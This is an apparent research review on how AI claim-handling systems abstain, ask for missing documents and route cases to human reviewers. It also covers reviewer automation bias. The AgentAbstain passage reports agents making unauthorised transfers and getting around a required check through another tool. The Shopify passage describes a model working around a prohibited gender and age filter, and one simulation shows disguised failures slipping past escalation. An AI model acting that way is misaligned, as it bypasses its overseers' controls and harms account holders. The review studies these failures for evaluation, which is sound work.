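*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but don't indicate this in their output.

All of these models are now old, but later studies mostly found similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared two versions of each of six newer open models and found a larger gap between answering well and abstaining well in the reasoning versions. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), models received a picture and an instruction for a robot. GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings, while model size made little difference.

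In the same study, six models abstained on average in 41.3% of cases when the object named in the instruction was missing from the picture, but in only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object. If this carries over to documents, the insurer should worry more about an ambiguous report than a missing one.

Chatrath and colleagues found that more reasoning neither helped nor hurt. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.6% at the low reasoning setting and 72.3% at both medium and high, although it wrote 72% more text at high than at low. They report overall accuracy for this test, which could hide a shift between the two errors.

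Current models abstain at such different rates that a general statement about "reasoning models" is of little use to a buyer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 48%, and OpenAI's newer Astra on 63%.

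Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average, when it should have raised it much more. The increase was 11 points each for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and too small to distinguish from chance for the other six models. Astra's high rate therefore mostly reflects a general tendency to abstain. Some of those abstentions may be justified, because a model may not have learned the answer to a question about Arctic science. That reason doesn't apply to a claim file, because the model is given the evidence.

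An insurer that moved from GPT-5.6 to Astra might find that a system that almost never asked for documents now asked all the time.

### Do models abstain more when errors cost more?

Paying a fraudulent claim costs an insurer far more than sending a householder an unnecessary question. A sensible system would take this into account. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model that is right with probability c can expect

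c − λ(1 − c)

points from answering. This is above zero only if

c > λ / (1 + λ)

The model should therefore answer if it is more than 50% sure when λ is 1, 91% sure when λ is 10, and 99% sure when λ is 100. The kitchen-sink record has a stated confidence of 0.93, which would justify a decision at a penalty of 10 but not at 100.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models follow this logic. They stated the penalty in the prompt, varied it from 0 to 100, and let the models answer or abstain on questions that ranged from school maths to Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard expert questions. The models' abstention rates and stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, so growing certainty doesn't explain why they kept answering. On the hardest set, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's choices to answer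 or abstain matched its stated confidence in only 26% of cases. An explicit instruction to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the formula to the models' stated confidence instead of letting the models choose whether to answer. This improved all ten models' scores on the hardest questions. GPT-5 mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where abstaining on everything scores 0. But all ten still scored below zero, so the insurer would have done better with a model that never answered. The formula works only if the stated confidence is accurate. For instance, Gemini 3 Flash's confidence averaged 89% and was off by about 50 points.

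These were quiz questions with imaginary points, and most of the models were small or cheap versions. A current flagship model might respond better. Even so, relying on "mistakes are very expensive" in the prompt to make a model more cautious would be unwise. An insurer that wants a stricter threshold should set it in code.

### Does scoring teach models to guess?

One explanation for this behaviour, proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), is that developers train and compare models on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns none. Guessing is the better choice however small p is, so a model optimised for such scores learns to guess.

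The proposed remedy is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks so that errors cost points. With four options and a penalty of one third of a point, a blind guess earns

0.25 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0

and no longer beats abstaining.

*AbstentionBench* provides some evidence for this. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of Tülu, an open model, that its developers had published from each stage of training. Abstention fell after the last stage, in which the model earns a reward for answers that a program can verify, and the researchers suspect that this reward is the cause. However, abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate example answers. They suggest that this earlier drop happened because the examples contained few questions of this kind. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't test either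 in a controlled experiment.

Wang and colleagues' results show that changing the rules only at test time has limits. Supporters of the argument can reasonably reply that these models had already learned to guess, and that the penalty has to be part of training.

A more serious problem is that some models now abstain too much. Astra abstained on most of the answerable Arctic questions, and Ling and colleagues found that models often chose "Unknown" for logic problems with a definite answer. Penalties can make a model more cautious overall, but Claude Opus 5 already abstained slightly more often than the reference on the clinical cases. It needs to get better at recognising which files are incomplete, and rewarding caution in general would probably make it ask more needless questions.

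### Asking for the right document

The insurer's second rule requires the system to name the missing document, not just abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner whose vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight and who asks how much to give. A useful response asks for the dog's weight, but their benchmark gives the same credit for "I don't know". *CliniCARE-Bench* doesn't score questions the system asks, because it audits past cases and there is nobody to answer them.

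A tester can score requests by withholding a known document and comparing it with the list in the missing-items field. Two numbers are needed:

- Recall is the share of withheld items that the system asks for.
- Precision is the share of requested items that are really missing.

If the tester removes the repair estimate and the system asks for the estimate, the claim form and the photographs, recall is 100% but precision is 33%. The householder has to send two documents the insurer already has. A request for "any further documents" should count as a failure, because she can't tell which documents are needed.

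The available results measure parts of this skill. On MediQ, a medical dataset that tests whether models ask questions when a patient's details are incomplete, Kirichenko and colleagues found that some models recognised almost none of the unanswerable cases, and a model can't ask for details it hasn't noticed are missing. Chatrath and colleagues found that systems reported, or explicitly described as absent, 60% to 84% of the findings needed for a verdict. The systems had searched 69% to 90% of the required sources, so some apparently missing evidence was in records they never opened. Before the insurer's system sends a question, it should confirm from the log that the model has read the whole file.

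Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, describe a working system that returns the reason for an abstention as a JSON record. It belongs to Shopify, whose software runs online shops. A large model receives the merchant's request and passes it to a smaller specialised model, for example one that selects groups of customers. If the smaller model can't carry out the request, it returns one of four categories and a short reason:

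| Category | What the reason has to state | What the large model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | What is unclear | Ask what the merchant meant |
| Insufficient input | Which information is missing | Ask for it |
| Missing capability | Which function is unavailable | Explain the limit or offer an alternative |
| Misrouting | Which other model should handle it | Pass the request on |

Describing these categories in the prompt raised the share of correct responses from 68.5% to 70.5%, and training the smaller models on examples raised it to 78.9%. The examples came from real requests, and judge models, which had to agree unanimously, supplied most of the labels. Almost all of the gain was in selecting customers, where about 24% of requests called for abstention. On sales analysis, where fewer than 2% did, accuracy stayed at 75%, so the training didn't make that model abstain needlessly.

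Outside experts also rated 2,000 requests from June 2026. They judged the new system successful in 84% of cases and the old one in 71.5%. When the new system abstained, it was right 93% of the time, but it abstained on only 70% of the requests that called for it and over-committed on the other 30%. Shopify's researchers were testing their own product, and their results don't show separately how often the stated reason named the right missing item.

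One of their own examples suggests that this matters. A merchant asks for customers who bought products of the type French horns, trombones or trumpets. The trained model returns "insufficient input", and the assistant asks which products the merchant means by those names. The software may well need the exact catalogue entries, but the assistant's question doesn't mention them, and the merchant could reasonably think the request was already clear.

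The insurer can use code to check the list of required documents and make the simplest requests, such as asking for a missing estimate. It needs the model for gaps that can't be listed in advance, such as a plumber's report that describes the broken joint but omits the cause.

### Telling a refusal from an abstention

A model may refuse because the evidence is insufficient or because the action is forbidden. Kirichenko and colleagues chose their questions to test only the first kind of refusal, and left out refusals on grounds of safety or copyright. But their judge model only decides whether a response is an abstention, so a model that refused for the wrong reason could still receive credit.

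A tester can separate the two by varying the evidence and the permission independently. For the kitchen-sink claim there are four combinations:

| Request | File complete | Estimate missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the claim | approve | needs_information |
| Backdate the policy | refuse | refuse |

Adding the estimate should change the decision on the payment but not the refusal to backdate. If the system responds to the backdating request by asking for the estimate, it has mistaken missing evidence for the reason it can't backdate. The reverse test is to keep the file incomplete and change the system's permissions. If the insurer withdraws its authority to decide water claims, "needs_information" should become "refuse".

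A record in the Shopify system doesn't distinguish a prohibited function from one that hasn't been built yet. A merchant asks for male customers between 30 and 50. Privacy and compliance rules bar the system from filtering by gender or age, but the record lists the category as "missing capability" and the reason as these filters being unavailable.

If a refusal is reported as a technical limit, the next program or person may look for a way around it. Before the training, the smaller model did something similar by searching the merchant's own customer labels for "male" and "30-50 years old". At the insurer, a clerk who reads "date change unavailable" might try to help by changing the date in another system. "Not permitted under rule 4" would make it clear that the clerk shouldn't. Reporting missing evidence as a refusal is just as bad, because a householder whose file only lacks an estimate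 then has no reason to send one.

A correct refusal in the record also doesn't prove that the system took no action. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested agents, models that can act through software tools, on tasks where they should not have acted. On one group of these tasks, GPT-5.1 acted before abstaining in 10.1% of its runs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 8.6%. Both models made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required check was unavailable. Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required check by using a different tool. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

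A tester who read only the final records could count some of these runs as successful abstentions. For the request to backdate the policy, the insurer should give credit only if the record contains "refuse" and the log shows no attempt to change the date.

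## Replay studies on which cases to send to a person

A benchmark score gives the share of cases a system gets wrong, but the insurer also has to predict which ones, because a reviewer can only correct the claims she receives. Its third rule is one such prediction. It selects claims with conflicting evidence, sums above 5,000 euros, and denials. A replay study tests rules like this on saved cases.

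### How a replay works

The insurer runs the model once on each of a set of closed claims whose correct outcomes it knows. For every claim, it saves the record, whether the decision was correct, and one or more routing signals, which are numbers or flags available when the decision is made, such as the confidence of 0.93 in the kitchen-sink record. The insurer can then test any number of escalation rules on the saved records without running the model again. For each rule, it counts the claims that go to a person and the errors among the claims that don't.

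Here are six invented claims:

| Claim | Decision | Sum in euros | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | approve | 900 | 0.97 | yes |
| B | approve | 7,400 | 0.95 | yes |
| C | deny | 1,200 | 0.96 | no |
| D | approve | 3,200 | 0.93 | yes |
| E | approve | 2,100 | 0.70 | no |
| F | deny | 600 | 0.65 | yes |

The insurer's third rule sends B, C and F to a person. It catches the wrongful denial but still pays claim E, which the model wrongly approved. Sending every claim with a confidence below 0.9 catches E but misses the wrongful denial, which had a confidence of at least 0.9. Using both rules catches both errors but lowers coverage, the share of claims decided without review, to two in six.

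A fixed trigger depends on a fact about the claim, such as the amount claimed. It is easy to audit and to explain to a householder, and it catches some errors the model is confident about. A threshold depends on an estimate of how likely the model is to be right, so it can find doubtful claims that no trigger covers. But it is only as good as that estimate, and a new version of the model may need a new threshold.

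### When a review is worth its cost

The best threshold depends on what reviews and errors cost. Let p be the probability that the model's decision is correct and h the reviewer success rate, the share of escalated cases that end with a correct decision. Let e be the cost of a wrong decision and v the cost of a review. The expected costs are then

accepting the model's decision: (1 − p) · e

sending the claim to a person: v + (1 − h) · e

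Accepting is at least as cheap if

(1 − p) · e ≤ v + (1 − h) · e

Dividing by e and writing r for v/e gives

p ≥ h − r

Suppose a review costs the insurer 25 euros, a wrong decision costs 500 euros, and reviewers get 90% of escalated claims right. Then r is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.85. The kitchen-sink claim has a confidence of 0.93, so the insurer should accept the decision. Accepting it costs 0.07 × 500 = 35 euros on average, while a review costs 25 + 0.1 × 500 = 75 euros. If reviewers never made mistakes, the threshold would be 0.95 and the insurer should send the same claim to a person, because a review would cost 25 euros, less than the 35 euros for accepting the decision.

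*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one. The formula makes three assumptions, and an insurance claim can violate all of them.

This threshold requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that 93% of claims with a confidence of 0.93 are correct. If only 80% of them are, accepting one costs an average of 100 euros, 25 more than reviewing it. Shaikh proves that, at this threshold, the average loss from bad estimates is at most the cost of an error times the average size of the estimation error. Here that limit is 500 × 0.13 = 65 euros. Stated confidence is often far from calibrated. An example is the 50-point gap that Wang and colleagues found for Gemini 3 Flash.

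The formula also treats the cost of an error as constant. If a wrong payment costs the insurer the whole sum, the threshold is 0.775 for a claim of 200 euros and about 0.897 for one of 7,400. The threshold never rises above h, however large the sum, so if reviewers are right 90% of the time, a claim on which the model is truly 93% reliable should never go to them. The limit of 5,000 euros therefore needs another justification, such as reviewers taking more time over large claims and getting more of them right.

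Wrongful denials are a more serious problem for the formula. A wrongful denial costs the householder money but costs the insurer nothing unless she complains. An insurer that counted only its own losses would set the cost of a wrongful denial near zero and never review denials. It has to include her loss in e, or keep a fixed trigger for denials as the third rule does.

The formula uses one reviewer success rate, h, for every claim. Claims that are hard for the model may well be hard for a person too, so the actual rate is probably lower for the claims that a threshold selects than for claims in general.

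### A second model that predicts errors

Stated confidence is not the only possible routing signal. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict when the first one is wrong. Their task was content moderation, in which a language model judges whether a text or video falls into a category such as hate or violence. The language model had to answer with one of four codes:

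| Code | Meaning | Equivalent at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | The policy does not cover the damage |
| 1 | Yes | The policy covers the damage |
| 2 | Inconclusive evidence | The plumber's report omits the cause |
| 3 | Inconclusive definition | The policy does not define "sudden", and the joint dripped for a day before it burst |

Bachar and colleagues propose different responses to codes 2 and 3. They would send cases with unclear evidence to a senior reviewer and use cases with an unclear definition to improve the policy. A claims reviewer could decide the dripping joint case, but the same question would come up with the next leak until somebody rewrote the clause. The study doesn't report how often the model chose correctly between the two codes. Clinical systems were poor at distinguishing missing data from medical ambiguity, which is a similar task.

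The second model is a ridge regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted signals to estimate the probability that the language model's answer is correct. The signals are the probabilities that the language model gave to the possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it used code 2 or 3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the case goes to a person. Bachar and colleagues trained the regression on about 3,500 text decisions with known answers and tested it on about 900 others, 150 of which the language model had got wrong. They compared it with simple signals, such as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers.

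The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. The number of errors caught and the last row follow by arithmetic from the published scores.

| | Never escalate | Best simple signal | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught, of 150 | 0 | 117 | 105 |
| Cost by the study's formula | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| Reviews plus missed errors | $127 | about $207–231 | about $118–127 |

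The second model more than halved the number of reviews and still caught nearly as many errors. That is a real improvement in the routing signal. The fall in cost from $132 to $38 is harder to interpret. The study's formula charges for every review and every missed error, then subtracts the cost of an error for each one caught. But a caught error already lowers the total because it is no longer a missed one, so the formula counts it twice. Without the extra credit, the second model is still much cheaper than the simple signal, but it costs about the same as never escalating at all. (The ranges in the last row come from small inconsistencies in the published figures.)

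This follows from the high cost of reviews. In the study, a review costs about 64% as much as an error, and reviewers make no mistakes. A review therefore saves money only if the answer is more than 64% likely to be wrong, which puts the threshold at a 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 probability of being right. Errors made up 71% of the cases that the second model escalated, which is barely enough for the reviews to save money, but only 35% of the cases escalated using the simple signal.

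At the insurer's ratio of 0.05, the ranking could change. With perfect reviewers, the second model's 45 missed errors and 148 reviews would cost as much as 52.4 missed errors, while the simple signal's 33 missed errors and 331 reviews would cost as much as 49.6. The second model would probably win again with a threshold suited to the new ratio, but an insurer can't adopt a threshold from a study with different costs.

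The results were weaker on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For GPT-4o-mini, the second model reduced escalations from 107 to 80 and the cost, by the study's formula, from $37 to $22. For Llama 3.2 and two Qwen models, using the second model was no cheaper than using the best simple signal. For two of the nine language models, the cost stayed above $42, the cost of never escalating. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cost fell from $51 to $40 because the second model escalated 20 videos instead of 90, but its overall score for telling correct answers from wrong ones also fell. Each video test set contained only 45 errors, so small differences between methods mean little.

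Seven of the nine authors work for Zefr, a company that checks online content for advertisers, so they have a commercial interest in the method. The language models are older and mostly small.

For most language models on the text data, removing the answer probabilities from the second model raised costs the most. An insurer that wants to copy the design may not be able to get these probabilities, because providers of commercial models don't always disclose them. Bachar and colleagues also tried asking the language model to reason step by step before it answered, but they dropped that version because it made the model more confident without making its confidence more accurate. An insurer whose model reasons before it writes the record should therefore test its routing signal on records produced that way.

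### How much review a target requires

An insurer may not know what an error costs. It can instead set a target, such as 95% correct decisions, and look for the rule that reaches it with the fewest reviews. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath and colleagues apply this method to the 750 clinical audits of their benchmark. They define the reliability of the model and its reviewers together as

R = c · a + (1 − c) · h

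where c is coverage, a is the accuracy of the cases accepted without review, and h is the reviewer success rate.

They ran each of 16 systems on all the cases and split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On the development half, they chose the confidence threshold that needed the fewest reviews, then applied it unchanged to the held-out half. Testing on held-out cases matters because a threshold chosen as the best of many partly fits chance features of the cases used to choose it.

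A good result on the held-out half can also be luck, so Chatrath and colleagues used the number of accepted cases and the number of correct ones to calculate a lower bound, the lowest accuracy still plausible at 95% confidence. They put this bound into the formula in place of *a*, and the rule qualified only if the resulting reliability still reached the target. To improve the odds of passing, they required five extra percentage points on the development half. With this margin, 95% of the rules qualified across all systems and 31 targets, compared with 46% without it.

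Their main comparison is between two systems with almost the same accuracy and a target of 76%:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, development half | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Quality of the routing signal (AUROC) | 0.681 | 0.601 |
| Share of held-out cases reviewed | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Reliability | 0.856 | 0.828 |
| Lower bound | 0.826 | 0.797 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling the two groups apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. GPT-5.4 needs about a third more reviews because its confidence is a poorer guide to its errors. Across the 16 systems, AUROC ranged from 0.563 to 0.711 and was almost unrelated to accuracy, so an insurer can't infer from a benchmark ranking how well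 a model's confidence will work for routing cases.

Sonnet needed less review than GPT-5.4 in every comparison, but the size of the difference is less certain than the table suggests. At a target of 71%, Sonnet needed 12.0% and GPT-5.4 needed 12.5%, though GPT-5.4 narrowly failed to qualify. At 80%, they needed 41.6% and 59.2%. When Chatrath and colleagues also counted a correct verdict as a failure if the system had taken a prohibited shortcut, the figures for the 76% target were 41.6% and 46.9%.

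One reason is that many systems use only a few confidence values. A threshold can't separate cases that all have a confidence of 95%, so the amount of review changes in jumps. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the best routing signal but required review of 61.9% of cases at the 76% target, because its nearest usable threshold was far stricter than the target required. MiniMax M3, with the same accuracy and a poorer signal, required review of only 33.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and its only qualifying rule sent every case to a person.

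### What the assumed reviewer contributes

No clinician reviewed the escalated cases in this study, so every result depends on the assumed reviewer success rate of 90%.

The published numbers show how much Sonnet's rule depends on it. Reviewed cases contribute 0.296 × 0.9 = 0.266 to the lower bound of 0.826, so accepted cases contribute the remaining 0.560. The rule therefore qualifies only if

0.560 + 0.296 · h ≥ 0.76

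which gives h ≥ 0.68. This agrees with the value of 0.677 that Chatrath and colleagues report. For GPT-5.4, they report 0.805. The system that sends more cases to people also needs better people.

The paper's appendix varies the assumption differently, choosing a new threshold for each value of h. With h at 0.80, Sonnet's new rule sends 41.6% of cases to review instead of 29.6%. The old rule would still have qualified, with a lower bound of about 0.80. The new rule is stricter because selection on the development half requires the extra five points.

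A system that sends few cases to people can fail no matter how good the reviewers are. GLM-5.2 escalated 10.9% of its cases and reached a reliability of 0.762, just above the target, but its lower bound was 0.725. Perfect reviewers would raise that bound by only 0.109 × 0.1, or about one percentage point.

The assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time also limits reliability. If the accepted cases are less accurate than that, no rule can raise reliability above 90%. At a target of 85%, every system sent more than 90% of its cases to review, partly because the safety margin raises the requirement on the development half to 90%, the same as the reviewers' success rate. A target of 76% is low for decisions about people's money, but these systems could not have gone much higher without sending most of the work to people.

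Across all targets and systems, the average review rate rises from 38.9% with perfect reviewers to 76.3% with reviewers who are right 80% of the time. Under the cost formula, worse reviewers lead to fewer reviews because the formula avoids reviews that cost more than they save. A fixed target has to be met regardless of cost, and it takes more reviews to meet when each one corrects fewer errors. An insurer with weak reviewers and a strict target can therefore pay for many reviews that correct few errors, so it should measure h before choosing a target.

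### Fixed triggers compared with a threshold

Chatrath and colleagues also tested a fixed trigger. They sent every indeterminate verdict to a person and applied a confidence threshold only to the "yes" and "no" verdicts, then compared this with applying a threshold to every case. They expected the trigger to waste reviews on indeterminate verdicts that were correct.

Averaged over all systems and targets, the rule with the trigger sent 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% for the threshold alone. Part of that gap comes from the jumps between usable thresholds. In a comparison that removes this effect, the rule with the trigger needed more review to reach 80% reliability for 10 of the 16 systems, but 2.2 percentage points less on average. The two rules are therefore about equally good, which is a better result for the trigger than the researchers had predicted.

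The systems' accuracy on each verdict explains why:

| Verdict | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 89.4% | 85.6% |
| No | 89.1% | 65.7% |
| Lack of data | 83.9% | 54.4% |
| Medically ambiguous | 79.7% | 33.6% |

The systems were about as confident in "no" as in "yes", but "no" was wrong more than twice as often. A confidence threshold makes almost no use of this difference, while a trigger based on the verdict uses it fully. Confidence was still useful within each verdict, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.67. An insurer should therefore use both the verdict and confidence to decide which cases to send to a person. Chatrath and colleagues also expect a combined rule to do better than either alone.

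These figures show that a model can be less accurate on one answer than on the other without its stated confidence reflecting the difference. They don't show that the insurer's model is worse at denials, because a "no" in a clinical audit is not a denied claim. The insurer can check this by counting errors separately for approvals and denials among its own closed claims.

A trigger can become outdated without anyone noticing. If a new model returned "lack of data" only when data were lacking, a rule that sends all such verdicts to a person would waste most of those reviews. The insurer would find out only by checking how often reviewers change the verdict. This applies to triggers meant to catch errors, but the insurer may want a person to review every denial even if reviewers rarely change the verdict, because a wrongful denial harms the householder.

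### When reviewers cannot keep up

So far, a review has cost the same however many claims are waiting. After a winter storm, hundreds of householders report burst pipes in the same week, and each claim sent to a person delays the others. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include this delay in the threshold. They replace the cost of the review with M, which is that cost plus the expected cost of making the queue longer. Their experts never make mistakes, so the system accepts an answer if

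p ≥ 1 − M/e

If reviewers make mistakes, h replaces the 1. Suppose the insurer has one reviewer who finishes one claim a day, and each day of waiting costs 5 euros. A claim that joins 20 others waits 20 days, which adds 100 euros to the 25 for the review. The threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.9 − 125/500 = 0.65. The true threshold is even lower, because reviewing this claim also delays claims that arrive later.

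A claim with a confidence of 0.80 would therefore go to a person in a quiet week and be paid automatically after a storm. That may be sensible for small payments, but it is hard to defend for denials, since a householder's chance of review shouldn't depend on how many neighbours also had burst pipes. When the queue is full, Saketos and colleagues' model allows no further escalation and the system accepts the machine's answer. At the insurer, accepting a 7,400-euro claim for this reason would be a missed escalation. The software should hold such claims until a reviewer is free, and vary the threshold only for claims that no fixed rule covers.

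The same study addresses a problem that doesn't show up in a replay, where the insurer knows the right outcome of every claim. In daily use, the insurer learns whether the model was right only if a person reviewed the claim. Suppose the model is right on the first few reviewed claims with a confidence of 0.90. The system may then stop sending such claims to people. If the model's real accuracy on them is 70%, nobody will find out, because no one checks them any more.

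Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system assume the lowest accuracy consistent with its evidence. With little evidence, this estimate is low, so the claims keep going to reviewers. The estimate rises as reviewers confirm more of the model's answers. An insurer could achieve something similar with less mathematics by reviewing a small random sample of the claims that its rules would let through.

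Their routing signal is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. This is easy to obtain from any commercial model, but it misses errors that a model makes every time, and the clinical systems made many of those. The tests used Qwen models on maths problems and medical exam questions. In a test on the medical questions, taking account of the queue was essential when the experts couldn't keep up, but brought no benefit when they could answer each question before the next one arrived. These experts were simulated and always right, so the tests didn't measure how tired reviewers perform at the end of a long queue.

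### Escalating before the model has finished

All these rules apply only once the record is finished. A model could also hand over the claim while it is still reading the file, for example when it finds that the surveyor contradicts the plumber. Shaikh studies when a model should do this. In his setup, a small model works through a task in steps and after each one updates its estimate of whether it will eventually succeed. At any step it can hand the task to a stronger model, which stands in for the human reviewer.

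The obvious method is to compare the cost of handing over now with the cost of finishing alone. If each step costs k and n steps remain, this gives the earlier threshold plus the cost of the remaining work:

h − r + n · k/e

The threshold is highest at the start, when the most work remains, and it doesn't account for information the next few steps could provide. As a result, the small model hands over too early.

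Shaikh demonstrates this in a simulation of 40,000 tasks with 40 steps each. The small model succeeds on 60% of tasks and the stronger one on 90%. An error costs 1, a handover 0.15 and a step 0.002. After the first step, the threshold is

0.9 − 0.15 + 39 × 0.002 = 0.828

The small model starts from an estimate of 0.60, so it hands over 62% of tasks immediately, when it has learned almost nothing about them. Shaikh calculates a better schedule backwards from the last step, taking into account the value of further evidence. The threshold in this schedule stays below 0.1 until the end, then jumps to 0.75.

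| Rule | Tasks handed over | Correct answers | Cost of steps and handovers, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with finishing alone | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Take future evidence into account | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The 96% accuracy is higher than the stronger model's own 90%. Shaikh warns against reading anything into this, because the simulated stronger model does equally well on easy and hard tasks, which real reviewers probably don't.

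In another simulation, Shaikh changed some of the failing tasks so that their signals looked like those of successful ones. Disguising 30% of the failures reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7% and the share of tasks handed to a person from 47% to 37%. An insurer that monitored only its escalation rate would see fewer claims going to people and might think the model had improved.

Shaikh, an independent researcher, also reports that in a test with two real coding models, handing over midway gave better results for the same cost than deciding afterwards. The test used a constant threshold, so it didn't check the calculated schedule.

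Stopping the model early saves the insurer little, because reading a claim file costs a few cents of computing, compared with 25 euros for a review. The model may as well finish its record, but stopping early makes sense before a step that the insurer can't easily undo, such as a payment or a letter of denial.

It is also harder to test, because saved runs can't show what happens after the handover, just as they can't show what follows a question to the claimant. A replay can still find the step at which the model would have handed over each claim, because nothing before that step changes. But the insurer has to give a reviewer the half-read file to learn what they would decide.

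## Studies of whether human reviewers catch the errors

Escalation protects the householder only if the reviewer corrects the errors in the cases they receive. This is hard when the machine's answer is already on the screen, because people tend to accept automated recommendations and disregard contrary information. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

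*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she signs a denial that the file contradicts, and an error of omission when she overlooks an exclusion because the record doesn't mention it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known measurement, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

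### How many errors reviewers catch

Most recent experiments with language models involve doctors. Reviewers' performance at catching errors ranges from poor to fairly good, depending on the task and how obvious the errors are.

Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct a given error adequately. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

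Reviewers trained to use AI critically can still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on such use. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors named the correct main diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the doctors got about 62% of those cases right.

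Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a system's own errors instead of planted ones. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. They answered each question alone, then saw the system's answer with the passages it cited, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

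The average conceals two opposite effects, which the published counts make it possible to separate:

| Correct answers by physicians | System right (644 decisions) | System wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the system's answer | 73% | 52% |
| After seeing it | 90% | 34% |

The physicians did worse on the system's errors after seeing its answer than they had alone. In 44 of the 92 decisions where the system was wrong, the physician had also been wrong at first, and none of these ended with a correct answer. The system was right in 87.5% of all decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher on average by accepting every answer.

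Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging result in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They placed 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors examined each patient and chose doses of two drugs before seeing an AI recommendation. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are counted. The nurse's scripted attempts to change their minds succeeded only 5% of the time.

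However, the doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of those objections may have been reasonable, because nobody knows the ideal doses for these patients. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, which are easier to detect than a plausible wrong diagnosis. The insurer's reviewer would probably notice a payment of 320,000 euros for a kitchen floor, but she could easily miss a quotation that leaves out an exception.

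### Reviewers of discriminatory advice

An error can also be a pattern that shows up only across many cases. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times in a row. One group had no AI support, one had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

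The professionals followed both systems equally often. Without AI they had slightly favoured women, but with the generic system they favoured men, and they also chose fewer Italians. A warning and the power to override the system therefore did not prevent discrimination.

However, even when the system clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The advice still affected outcomes, because a small push in the same direction adds up over many decisions. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarises the study for the Commission, emphasises that people followed fair and unfair advice equally, but readers should also know that they followed neither very closely.

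Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest another obstacle. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. An insurer's reviewer may likewise be unwilling to challenge a denial that saves the company money.
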